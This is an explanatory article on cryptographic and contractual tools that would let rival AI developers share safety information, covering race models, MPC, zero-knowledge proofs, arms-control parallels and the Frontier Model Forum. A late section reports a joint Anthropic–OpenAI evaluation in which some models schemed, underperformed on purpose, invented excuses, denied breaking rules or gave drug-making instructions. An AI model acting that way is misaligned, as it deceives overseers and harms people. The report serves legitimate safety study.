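# Privacy-preserving technology for safety cooperation between rival AI developers

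## Why rival AI developers withhold safety information, and the tools that might help

Privacy-preserving safety cooperation lets competing AI developers answer an agreed question using information that each keeps secret. Two companies might want to know whether the same attacker has probed both of them, how many serious failures their industry had last quarter, or whether a rival has really stopped a training run. Neither will open its logs to the other. Privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs), which let people use data for an agreed purpose while limiting what else anyone learns from it, offer a way to get such answers without handing over the logs. Most PETs come from cryptography, and some depend on specially protected chips. Their best-known uses involve personal data such as medical records. Applying them to AI companies' secrets is a newer idea, and much of the work is still at the proposal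 stage.

### How careful developers end up racing

Suppose two developers are each close to releasing a similar system. Each would like to test for another three months if the other does too. But each fears that the other won't wait, and a developer that waits alone will fall behind, so both cut their tests short. They end up in roughly the same competitive position as if both had waited, but with riskier products. This is a coordination failure, an outcome that every party likes less than another they could reach together, but that none can escape by acting alone.

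In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, examined how AI companies could end up in a race to the bottom on safety. They pointed out that drug companies also benefit from moving fast but generally avoid such a race. They thought this was most likely because regulation, liability and customers had made unsafe drugs expensive to sell. Those pressures looked weaker in AI, where buyers can hardly judge the safety of a complex model and many of the harms fall on people who never bought it.

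In their terms a developer "cooperates" by keeping its investment in safety at an acceptable level; it goes on competing in everything else. Let p be the probability it gives to its rival doing the same. Let a be the value to it of both being careful, b the value of being careful alone, c the value of cutting corners while the rival is careful, and d the value of both cutting corners. Being careful is then the rational choice when

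p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

and the five factors that make cooperation likelier each move one of these letters. High trust is a larger p. Shared upside is a larger a, as when early safety norms spare the whole industry a scandal. The other three are easier to see in older industries, and OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary for general readers, supplies the cases. Low exposure means a higher b: once the European Union required lead-free solder, an electronics maker that complied had little to fear from one that did not, since the other firm could not sell there. Low advantage means a lower c, and a maker of USB connectors gains nothing by departing from the standard because its plugs will not fit. Shared downside means a lower d. After the Three Mile Island accident the American nuclear operators, who had all suffered from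 one plant's failure, set up and paid for a private body that evaluates plants and shares the results within the industry.

A developer can raise its rivals' p by sharing safety information that shows how it really behaves. But if sharing that information also reveals secrets, it lowers the developer's own b, because a rival that gives nothing back keeps what it has learned.

Askell and colleagues deliberately make their model tend towards pessimism. They assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, though they concede this may be untrue, since late entrants to a market often do better. As a worst case, they mostly treat companies as if profit were their only motive. Their assumption that each developer can see exactly what the other is doing is optimistic, however, because in practice a company may be unable to tell whether a competitor is keeping its word.

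### What developers keep to themselves

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), a paper on American antitrust law, lists what competing developers could usefully share or do together, including reports of incidents and near misses, safety methods, joint tests, pooled computing power, and an agreement to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. The reasons for holding back differ from item to item.

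AI developers have a reason to keep quiet about incidents, which are cases in which an AI system behaves in an undesired or unexpected way that causes or could cause harm. As Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) observed in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a company that discloses an incident bears the bad publicity, while everyone benefits from the lessons. So each developer knows its own failures in detail but very little about other developers' failures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes that insurers collect the records, describes this as depth without breadth, and regards anonymising and pooling them as "an eminently solvable engineering problem". That may be too optimistic, because when only a handful of companies build the most capable models, the details of an unusual failure can identify its source even with the name removed. Near misses are easier to keep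 quiet than incidents that cause harm, because there is no injured party to report them.

Dangerous-capability results come from tests of whether a model could, for instance, help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. A rival can use such a result to work out how strong an unreleased model is, and a thief can use it to see which model is worth stealing. Companies' promises to share these results are loosely worded. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's published policy half marks for sharing with peers and governments because the policy relied on phrases such as "may" and "aim to" and made an exception for proprietary and sensitive information.

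Attack methods should be the easiest information for rivals to share, because developers face common attackers and a method that works on one model often works on several. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI products and found limited sharing, especially between developers. A researcher who finds a flaw common to many models generally has to report it to each company separately. Developers are reluctant to share partly for security reasons, since a full description of an attack also describes the defence that failed, and partly for legal ones. *AI Integrity* (2026) warns that existing exemptions from antitrust law, which prohibits collusion between competitors, may not cover exchanges about attacks specific to machine learning, such as data poisoning, in which someone plants corrupt examples in the training data.

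A safety technique can also be a commercial asset, because making a model more reliable may help it sell. Rivals can use figures on compute, the processing power a company uses, to guess the size and timing of its next model. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues asked for at least one laboratory to measure and report the computing power behind a single project in great detail, which suggests how little was public at the time.

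Willingness to pause is perhaps the most awkward fact for a company to disclose. A company that admits it would pause if others did may look worried or behind, and its investors will hear the admission as well as its rivals. An agreement between competitors to hold back products is also close to what antitrust law exists to prevent. Felstead argues that the possibility of legal action can deter cooperation, even when the fear has little basis in law.

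When companies withhold safety information, they repeat one another's mistakes. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that a failure or attack discovered by one organisation often stays unknown to the others until it happens again. The more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts consulted for the paper ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among the priorities for AI security. Three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers. The paper lists several recommendations that could widen Irregular's market, and information sharing is not one of them. The paper also calls for privacy-preserving ways to share incidents, through anonymisation, aggregation and access controls, which are much simpler than the cryptography described below.

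### Fear of exposure and lack of proof

In these cases, the holder of a fact fears exposure, and the receiver cannot tell whether a claim is true. Even a company that had completely overcome this fear would still face doubts about its claims. Publishing incidents regularly would show that it finds and admits some of them, but Brundage and colleagues note that it would need some further mechanism to show that the list is complete. They ask for "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that outsiders can test against evidence and argument. Among other things, they want developers to be able to tell whether competitors are following best practice or cutting corners.

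Ordinary ways of proving a safety claim increase a developer's exposure. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) traces this to three problems, including the copy problem and the bundling problem. The copy problem is that no technical obstacle stops someone who receives information from passing it on or using it for another purpose. The bundling problem is that one fact can rarely be shared without revealing others. A driving licence, for example, proves its owner's age to a barman but also shows their name, address and photograph, and the date of birth would prove nothing if it were cut out of the card. Similarly, a log that proves a developer ran a safety test will probably also reveal the questions, the model's answers and much about the model.

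The traditional solution is a trusted third party who sees everything and reports only the conclusion. This creates the recursive oversight problem, in which the overseer knows more than anyone else and somebody has to watch the overseer. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) applies this analysis to AI and adds an edit problem, which is that whoever stores a piece of information can alter it before sending it on. In the paper's example, someone who receives a model that has passed an audit may want proof that nobody has modified it since.

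### The basic tools

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code of fixed length. The same file always gives the same code, the smallest change gives a completely different one, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code. A developer can therefore publish the code for a hidden value now and reveal the value later, and others can check that it hasn't changed. This is called a commitment, and it works like sealing a football prediction in an envelope before the match. If the prediction can only be "win", "draw" or "loss", anyone could hash all three words and see which code matches. To prevent this, the person making the prediction attaches a long random number to the word before hashing and reveals both afterwards.

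Secure multi-party computation (MPC) is a protocol that lets several parties compute a joint result while each keeps its input secret from the others. The computer scientist Andrew Yao introduced the idea in 1982 with a puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their fortunes. A solution can be illustrated with boxes. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a whole number of millions between one and ten. Alice lines up ten identical boxes with removable number tags. In each box she puts a slip marked "yes" if her fortune is larger than the number on the tag and "no" if it is not. She then shuts the boxes and leaves the room. Bob, who has four million, takes box four, removes its tag and destroys the other nine unopened. They open the remaining box together, and the slip shows whether Alice is richer. Bob has not read any of the other slips, and Alice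 does not know which box he kept.

Real protocols do this with encryption, so Alice doesn't have to trust Bob to leave the other boxes shut, and they can handle far more than a comparison. But Alice can still lie by filling the boxes as though she had nine million when she has three. The answer may also reveal more than who is richer. For example, if Alice has two million and turns out to be richer, Bob must have exactly one million.

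Private set intersection (PSI), a specialised relative of MPC, shows two parties which entries their lists share and hides the rest. Two friends could use it to find their mutual acquaintances without swapping address books.

Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on data without decrypting it. For example, someone who wants a stranger to add two private figures could add 700 to one and 300 to the other, hand over the altered figures, and subtract 1,000 from the total. Modern schemes are far harder to break and allow both addition and multiplication, which are enough to build up any calculation. According to Trask and colleagues, homomorphic encryption needs heavy computing even for fairly simple tasks, while secure multi-party computation (MPC) needs less computing but requires the parties to exchange many more messages.

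A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, suppose a colour-blind man has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and he doubts that they differ. He puts them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks a friend who sees colour whether he swapped them. The friend answers correctly every time. Someone who was guessing would have a 50% chance of being right in each round, and less than a one-in-a-million chance of being right in all of twenty rounds. The man is eventually convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which is red. The same kind of proof could let someone buying alcohol show that they are over 18 without revealing their date of birth.

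A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a part of a chip that keeps data encrypted while in use, so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. Similarly, a shopkeeper cannot read a customer's PIN from the card terminal on his counter. Enclaves usually come with attestation, a statement signed by the chip that identifies the software the enclave is running, so that a distant party can check it before sending any data. The protection depends on the security of the chip and the trustworthiness of the company that made it.

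Differential privacy means adding a measured amount of random noise to a result so that it reveals little about any one contributor. An old survey method for embarrassing questions works on the same principle. Each person tosses a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the person tosses again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, regardless of the truth. A single "yes" then proves nothing about the person who gave it, but researchers can still estimate how many people would truthfully say yes. If that share is t, the expected share of yes answers is t/2 + 1/4, so 40% of yes answers points to a true figure of about 30%. A person whose true answer is yes has a 75% chance of saying yes, compared with 25% for a person whose true answer is no. The ratio between these probabilities is three, and differential privacy sets an upper limit on ratios of this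 kind.

In federated learning, several data owners train one model together by sharing model updates instead of their data. Some phone keyboards learn to suggest the next word this way. Each phone adjusts a shared model to its owner's typing and sends only the adjustments to a central server, which averages them. The messages stay on the phone, but the adjustments can reveal fragments of them, so engineers often combine federated learning with MPC or differential privacy.

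### Structured transparency

Trask and colleagues start with what an exchange of information is meant to achieve and then look for suitable tools, rather than picking a fashionable tool and looking for a use. Structured transparency is their framework for judging an exchange by who may learn what, when, and what they may do with it, and by how each side can check the exchange. The aim is much older than computers. A secret ballot makes the total public while hiding each vote, and a bomb-sniffing dog can clear a suitcase without anyone searching through it.

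Trask and colleagues explain the framework's five guarantees using the example of a letter. Input privacy is like the envelope, which lets the postal service handle the letter without seeing its contents. Output privacy is like the writer's care to leave out anything from which the reader could deduce more than the writer meant to tell. Output privacy failed when Alice discovered that Bob has exactly one million, although the boxes had protected his input. Input verification is like the signature, which shows where the contents came from. Its electronic equivalent is a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone can check. Output verification is like the wax seal, which shows that nobody tampered with the letter on the way. In a calculation, it is evidence that the agreed program ran and gave this result. Flow governance is like a safe whose combination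 only the recipient knows. *Structured Transparency*, an Open University teaching page, gives a better analogy for several parties, a safe with one lock for each of them, so that nobody can change the arrangement without everyone's key.

Bluemke and colleagues describe an application close to what rival developers need. Members of a consortium would pool accident reports without revealing who sent each one, and the system would still prove that each report came from, say, a verified employee of a member institution. This requires both input privacy and input verification, a combination that paper documents can seldom provide. Bluemke and colleagues also sort most of the tools by the guarantee they provide. Their lists omit commitments and attestation, but it is clear from the definitions where both belong. They put zero-knowledge proofs under input verification, though these can also show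 that a calculation was done correctly.

| Tool | Guarantee it serves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Input verification (who supplied the data) | Whether the data are true |
| Commitment | Input verification (no change since publication) | Whether the data were true when the owner fixed them |
| MPC, including PSI | Input privacy; flow governance, since the parties must take part before anything runs | False inputs; what the answer itself reveals |
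| Homomorphic encryption | Input privacy | Whether the other side ran the agreed calculation |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Input verification; output verification | Everything outside the proven statement |
| Secure enclave with attestation | Input privacy; output verification | Flaws in the chip; trust in its maker |
| Differential privacy | Output privacy | Accuracy, above all with few contributors |
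| Federated learning | Input privacy, in part | What the model updates reveal |

No single tool in the table provides all five guarantees, so a working system will normally combine several. It may not need every guarantee. For an arrangement that used household meter data to save electricity, Trask and colleagues dropped both kinds of verification because they judged that nobody had a reason to falsify anything. Rival AI developers can rarely assume that about each other.

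The hardest gap for rival developers is input honesty, meaning whether the secret data a party feeds into a protocol are true and complete. A signature proves that a company sent a figure, and a commitment proves that it has not changed the figure since, but a company can leave its worst incident out of a file and still sign and commit to it. Output verification also needs work; the Open University page describes its methods as still under development. Trask and colleagues say the copy problem "can never truly be solved". Anyone who receives the agreed answer can repeat it to others, and only law or reputation restrains them.

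The tools can also serve bad purposes as well as good ones. Trask and colleagues call them "morally agnostic" and tell designers to ask for whom an ideal flow of information is ideal. This question matters especially between competitors, because a protocol that lets three companies total their incidents without showing their records would also let them total their sales or compare the prices they plan to charge.

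## Deciding which facts to share, and when sharing backfires

Rivals should settle on a question before they look at any tool, and it should be the narrowest question whose answer would change what somebody does. There is no point in building a protocol to tell a company about a competitor's tests if it would release its model next month regardless. If the company would wait three months on hearing that the competitor was also waiting, it needs only that fact. Sharing more, such as the competitor's test scores or the size of its data centres, gives people more to leak, steal or use to get ahead.

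### How much a developer needs to know

Suppose two developers have agreed to hold back a risky release. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If one races while the other holds back, the racer gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. If neither can check on the other, each does better by racing whatever the other does, since 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. So both race and get 1 each. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma.

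Now suppose that some form of monitoring catches a cheat with probability q, and that the other side then races too, which leaves the cheat with 1. The expected payoff from cheating is

(1 − q) × 4 + q × 1 = 4 − 3q

Restraint is worth 3, so it holds when 3 ≥ 4 − 3q. That requires q to be at least one third, so a check could miss two cheats out of three and still be enough. The threshold depends heavily on the value of racing alone. If that were worth 10, cheating would be worth 10 − 9q, and q would have to be at least 7/9, or about 78%.

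The example leaves out false alarms. If there is a 10% chance that a false alarm wrecks the agreement while both sides are keeping it, restraint is worth only 2.8 and q has to rise to 40%. The example also assumes that detection comes in time, but a developer caught after three months of secret training keeps whatever it gained. It treats the two developers as equals who know each other's payoffs and play once. A high q only makes restraint stable once it exists, because a developer that expects its rival to race regardless still prefers racing, which is worth 1, to restraint, which is worth 0. Finally, the example assumes that monitoring reveals only whether the other side has cheated, while real monitoring tends to reveal other things as well, including how strong the other side is.

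### Knowing a rival's strength

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a simple model in which knowing more about each other often does not make rivals behave more safely. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and some maximum µ, and each chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

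A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger µ is, the more capability decides the race and the less a team can gain by cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues worked out how much safety the teams would choose, given that every other team is making the same calculation, under three conditions. With two teams, and with 1 as the upper limit on s, the results are:

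- If nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, both choose s = µ/2e. Trimming safety by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cost is ε times the one-in-two chance that the team would have won anyway. The two balance when s × e/µ = 1/2.
- If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(e + 1). Weak teams gamble, because otherwise they will probably lose.
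- If everyone knows both capabilities, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead. A comfortable leader can afford to be careful, and a leader with a rival just behind it can't.

Putting numbers into the paper's formulas gives the following chances of disaster.

| Two teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity, capability matters more (e = 1, µ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
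| Moderate enmity, corner-cutting matters more (e = 0.5, µ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in both rows, but a company can't forget what it knows about its own models. The practical choice is therefore between the last two columns, and which one is safer depends on the row. When each team knows only its own capability, the winner is dangerous only if it is weak, which means every other team is weak too. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, a close race between the top two is enough to make the winner dangerous. If µ is large, two close teams are considerably more likely than a field of only weak ones.

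In this model the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. They write k for a state's capability minus its safety level, and give the first of two states this chance of winning:

exp(m × k₁) / (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂))

The number m measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time when m is 1 and 88% of the time when m is 10. As m grows toward infinity, the formula approaches the older model. With enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities was safer than private knowledge when m was below 6 and more dangerous when m was above 6. At m = 6, a lead of 0.2 wins about 77% of the time. When luck matters a lot, a state gains little by cutting corners, and one that can see it is far behind has less reason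 to gamble. When small leads are decisive, two states that discover they are level both drop their precautions. If the loser's technology can also cause a disaster, which seems closer to a market where several companies release models, the race becomes more dangerous whatever the states know.

The historical evidence for this is weaker than the mathematics. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles, the US Air Force privately believed it was far behind, and the United States built missiles quickly. When the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible disclosure might have prevented this race. But by their own figures, the United States went from 40 missiles to more than 1,000 between 1961 and 1965, after it knew it was ahead. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957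 fits better, because it showed the Americans that they were close behind and had to hurry, and they launched a satellite four months later.

AI developers thinking of pooling their capability scores would have to guess which side of the threshold they are on, since nobody has a good way to measure m. Emery-Xu and colleagues judge it from how confident the people in a race sounded. This uncertainty is a reason to leave capability scores out unless the arrangement needs them, as some do. *The IAEA Solution*, another model of technology races, describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The two could hardly sign it without knowing who is behind.

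Neither race model includes promises, so neither counts against checking whether a rival is keeping one. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that where agreements are possible, information can make everyone better off by letting each side match its conduct to the other's. In the payoff example, the detection probability q represents this kind of information.

### When a check exposes too much

Checking that a rival is keeping its word often also reveals how strong it is. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states seldom agree to limit their weapons when both sides would save money by it. They argue that fear of cheating can't fully explain this, because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go wherever they liked. But those inspectors would also see things unrelated to compliance. Monitoring therefore has to meet two requirements. It must catch cheating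 often enough to deter it, which they call the transparency requirement. It must also not reveal so much that the monitoring side would do better to break the deal and attack, which they call the security requirement.

The payoff example can include both requirements. Suppose that monitoring with detection probability q also gives the monitoring side information worth 4q to it if it breaks the deal and races. Breaking the deal is then worth 1 + 4q and keeping it is worth 3, so q can be at most one half. Any q between one third and one half satisfies both sides. If the same monitoring reveals information worth 8q, the maximum falls to one quarter, which is below the minimum of one third, so no deal is possible. Coe and Vaynman prove a general version of this result. They also prove that if monitoring revealed nothing except cheating, a deal would always be possible in their model, however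 strong the temptation to cheat.

Their clearest case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had concealed his weapons programmes. That office also protected his life, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. He obstructed the inspectors even after he had suspended the programmes, and American officials took this as a sign that he was hiding weapons. Between the world wars, the great powers were able to limit battleships without inspections because spies could see the ships being built. They could not agree on limits for aircraft or armies. Britain was afraid that inspectors would discover how small its stockpiles were.

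The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is more encouraging. American negotiators first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that they could not accept them at home. Later they devised a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of the permitted missiles made there. PETs offer AI developers much the same service. A record of all the work done on a company's chips could show that the company had stopped a training run, but would also reveal a good deal about its next model. A yes-or-no answer computed from that record reveals far less. A neutral inspector could also report only the answer, but the United States reportedly used the UN teams in Iraq for spying.

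Coe and Vaynman judge how serious the danger was largely from what officials said at the time, and officials who dislike a deal have good reason to cite secrecy. Soviet leaders eventually concluded that their own military objected to inspection more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect its strength. A company that says it can't answer a safety question without exposing trade secrets deserves similar scepticism. The trade-off is also not the only thing that matters. According to New Books Network, Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that political uncertainty at home, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible.

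### Revealing a secret only if the other side commits

Even a well-chosen fact can be dangerous to reveal first. Suppose two developers each privately know how long they could delay a release. If only one reveals its answer, say six months, its competitor learns how much time it has to get ahead.

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) explains that no one-sided promise leads to mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because the other side can defect and take the payoff of 4. Promises that depend on each other can work. Game theorists call a binding promise a commitment, which is different from the published code that fixes a hidden value. They have studied an extreme version in which the players are computer programs that read each other's source code before they act. A program can then follow the rule "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one", and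 nobody gains by submitting a different program. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) calls these early constructions brittle, since changing one character ends the cooperation. Later versions cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate too.

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, extended such games to players with private information. Earlier work mostly assumed that the players already knew the relevant facts about each other. In the extended games, a player can set conditions on what it discloses as well as on how it acts. One of the two developers might use the rule: "Reveal my figure and wait, provided that your rule reveals your figure and makes you wait. Otherwise reveal nothing." If the two rules are compatible, both figures are revealed and both developers are bound. If they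 aren't, both figures stay secret, and neither developer has lost anything by going first.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, under certain conditions, such rules can support efficient outcomes without a mediator. An outcome is efficient if, given the true facts, no other outcome would make one player better off without hurting another. DiGiovanni and Clifton also show how to implement the rules as programs accurately enough that no player can expect to gain more than a small amount ε by deviating.

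All this assumes that players are transparent to each other and can bind themselves, and DiGiovanni and Clifton describe their result as a model of ideal cooperation. A company's board can change its mind, and no company will let a rival read its plans as though they were code. Even for software agents, *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* warns that revealing source code may be impractical. Companies can still copy part of the idea by having an escrow agent hold both figures and release both or neither. An MPC protocol could come close to doing the same without the agent, and either method could handle a secret pledge to pause if others do. A contract would have to make the commitments binding, and a figure released on agreed terms may still be false.

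Being able to prove a fact can also be a risk. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies situations in which someone would rather keep a fact private, like an employee whose boss would pay her the bare minimum if he knew the least she would accept. Gaining the ability to prove that fact can leave her worse off. Likewise, if a developer has a tool for proving how long it can wait, rivals may draw their own conclusions when it doesn't use the tool.

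### Research that rivals could share

Rivals may want to share research as well as facts about themselves. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers this for governments, mainly those of the United States and China. Joint work might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or let a partner plant a backdoor (a hidden way into a system). The paper compares four areas of research against these risks and judges two less challenging than the others.

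One area is research on verification, meaning ways to check claims about an AI system or its hardware. A method for proving how much computing a training run used probably won't make anyone's model more capable. But a partner might build in a flaw that lets it fake compliance later, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying people to find such flaws. The other area is shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident. These mostly contain what everyone already knows, so there is little to leak, though governments and companies do try to shape standards in their own favour.

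Shared infrastructure looked harder, because computers bought for safety research can also train dangerous systems. Evaluation methods also looked harder, particularly for abilities such as hacking, where writing a good test requires sensitive knowledge. Some work in both areas still looked fairly safe, including general testing software and tests for false or biased model output.

Bucknall and colleagues reached these judgements by argument, and they don't weigh the benefits of cooperation in each area. Their favourable verdict on verification also covers only research on the tools. Using the finished tools inside a rival's data centre brings back the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe. As Bucknall and colleagues recognise, inspectors could learn about the site's hardware and security systems, so two governments might be willing to build a monitoring device together but refuse to install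 it.

Evaluation methods are awkward to share because some safety knowledge can also be used to make models more capable. Testers looking for dangerous abilities try to get the best performance they can from a model. One method, telling the model to "think step by step", improved results on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. A test for a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants a model with that ability a way to measure their progress. Some methods for making models safer also improve performance, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.

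In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Bucknall and colleagues note that these were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. AI developers can sometimes protect sensitive information in a similar way, by sharing a test result but not the method. But a reassuring result from a cursory test looks just like one from a thorough test, so developers may need to agree on a minimum standard of effort before sharing results.

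### Testing the question

Suppose two developers have agreed that neither will use more than a set amount of computing on any training run before March. "How far along is your next model?" is a bad question because it is about capability, and if the answers show that the two are level, both may speed up. "How much computing did you use last month?" is better, but the answer still gives a rival more information than the agreement requires. "Did any training run go over the limit last month?" has only two possible answers. Each developer can write down beforehand what it would do after each answer, and if it would do the same thing in both cases, it should drop the question.

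Yes-or-no answers can still reveal a lot if the other side can ask again with a different limit. Each answer can halve the number of possible values, so ten answers are enough to pick out one from 1,024. The developers should fix the limit and the number of times they can ask before they start. They should also work out whether monthly answers would come soon enough. These would be too late if a rival could gain a decisive lead in three weeks, but more frequent answers would reveal more about each company's schedule.

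They then need rough figures for how often the check would miss a breach and how often it would raise a false alarm, which they can compare with what a company could gain by cheating. For each possible answer the check could give, someone should ask whether the company that receives it would still want to keep the agreement, and what a thief could do with the answer or the data collected to produce it.

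The question must also be one that can be settled from records. Training runs use chips and electricity, so if a company falsely denied a run, its answer could at least be checked against other evidence. "Do you intend to keep to the limit next year?" fails this test because nothing in a company's files could show that a "yes" was false.

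## What AI companies already share under contract

Once rival developers have agreed on a question, the simplest way to answer it is to share the information directly, under a contract that limits how each may use it. The largest AI developers already do some of this, and it takes far less work than building a cryptographic protocol. How well it works depends on what each side could gain by breaking the contract and whether the other side would notice.

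### Sharing attacks through the Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. In March 2025 all six signed an agreement to tell each other about certain dangers of the most advanced models. Their lawyers and technical experts had spent about a year settling its scope. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that members can share. The first is weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. The second is threats, meaning attempts to break into models or tamper with them. The third is "capabilities of concern", such as signs that a model could act on its own or help someone build a weapon or attack computer networks.

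Sharing is voluntary, but the agreement restricts what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all for safety and security, including detecting threats, evaluating models and improving safeguards. Other members would struggle to check that a recipient keeps to these uses. For example, a company may use the information to create artificial training data that fixes a known safety gap, but nobody outside the company could easily tell whether the same data had also improved its product in other ways. The Forum says it has legal and technical systems that protect members' intellectual property and keep members within antitrust law, but it doesn't describe these systems.

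The known results come from the Forum's own accounts. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and hacking prompts that could have harmless or dangerous uses. In May it said that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements". Neither document describes a particular defence that a member repaired or says how often each member contributes, so outsiders cannot distinguish a member that shares a great deal from one that only receives information.

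The best-documented use of the channel concerns distillation, or training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely distil their own models but forbid competitors to distil them. In April 2026 Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported, citing unnamed people, that the three companies were using the Forum to detect such copying. OpenAI confirmed its participation, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. The companies had a common opponent and little reason to hide its methods from each other. They also had money at stake, since US officials reportedly estimate that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit. The case is therefore weak evidence of whether members would share facts that embarrass them.

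None of the three categories is specifically for a company's own accidents, although some accidents would fall under them. The Forum distinguishes voluntary sharing from formally reporting incidents to a government. It thinks near misses mostly belong in the voluntary channel and warns that companies will share less if taking part can oblige them to report. This is plausible, but the Forum's members are also the companies that would have to file the reports. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's director asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. Doubt apparently remained even after a signed agreement and a year of legal work.

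### Testing a rival's public models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and on 27 August they published their findings in parallel. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's account in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), whistleblowing, self-preservation, willingness to help people do harm, and the ability to undermine safety tests and human oversight. It used simulated situations, with some of the safeguards outside the models switched off. Such safeguards include filters that screen users' questions or models' answers. Removing them shows how the model itself behaves, but the results may overstate what an ordinary user could have obtained.

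Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that no model appeared seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that works through a problem before answering, behaved most robustly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to cooperate with misuse, and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs. VentureBeat reported that both companies found that reasoning models resisted jailbreaks better than general chat models such as GPT-4.1.

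The exercise also included tests for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its instructions. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* reports that reasoning models had both the highest and the lowest rates of scheming. Some models stated their intentions openly in their reasoning, while others underperformed on purpose or made up plausible excuses. Mint adds that Anthropic's models were more likely than OpenAI's to deny having broken a rule. Each company therefore published unflattering facts about the other's models and let the other do the same.

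This took less trust than it may seem, because the models were already public and a competitor could have run many of the same tests as a paying customer. Beyond what a customer would get, the competitor mainly received relaxed safeguards. But testing models that were already public meant that the results came late. By the time OpenAI (2025) published its half, it had already released GPT-5, which it said was substantially better in areas such as sycophancy. Tests before release could have changed what the companies put on sale, but they would also have shown each company how strong its rival's next model was.

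### The testing contract of 2026

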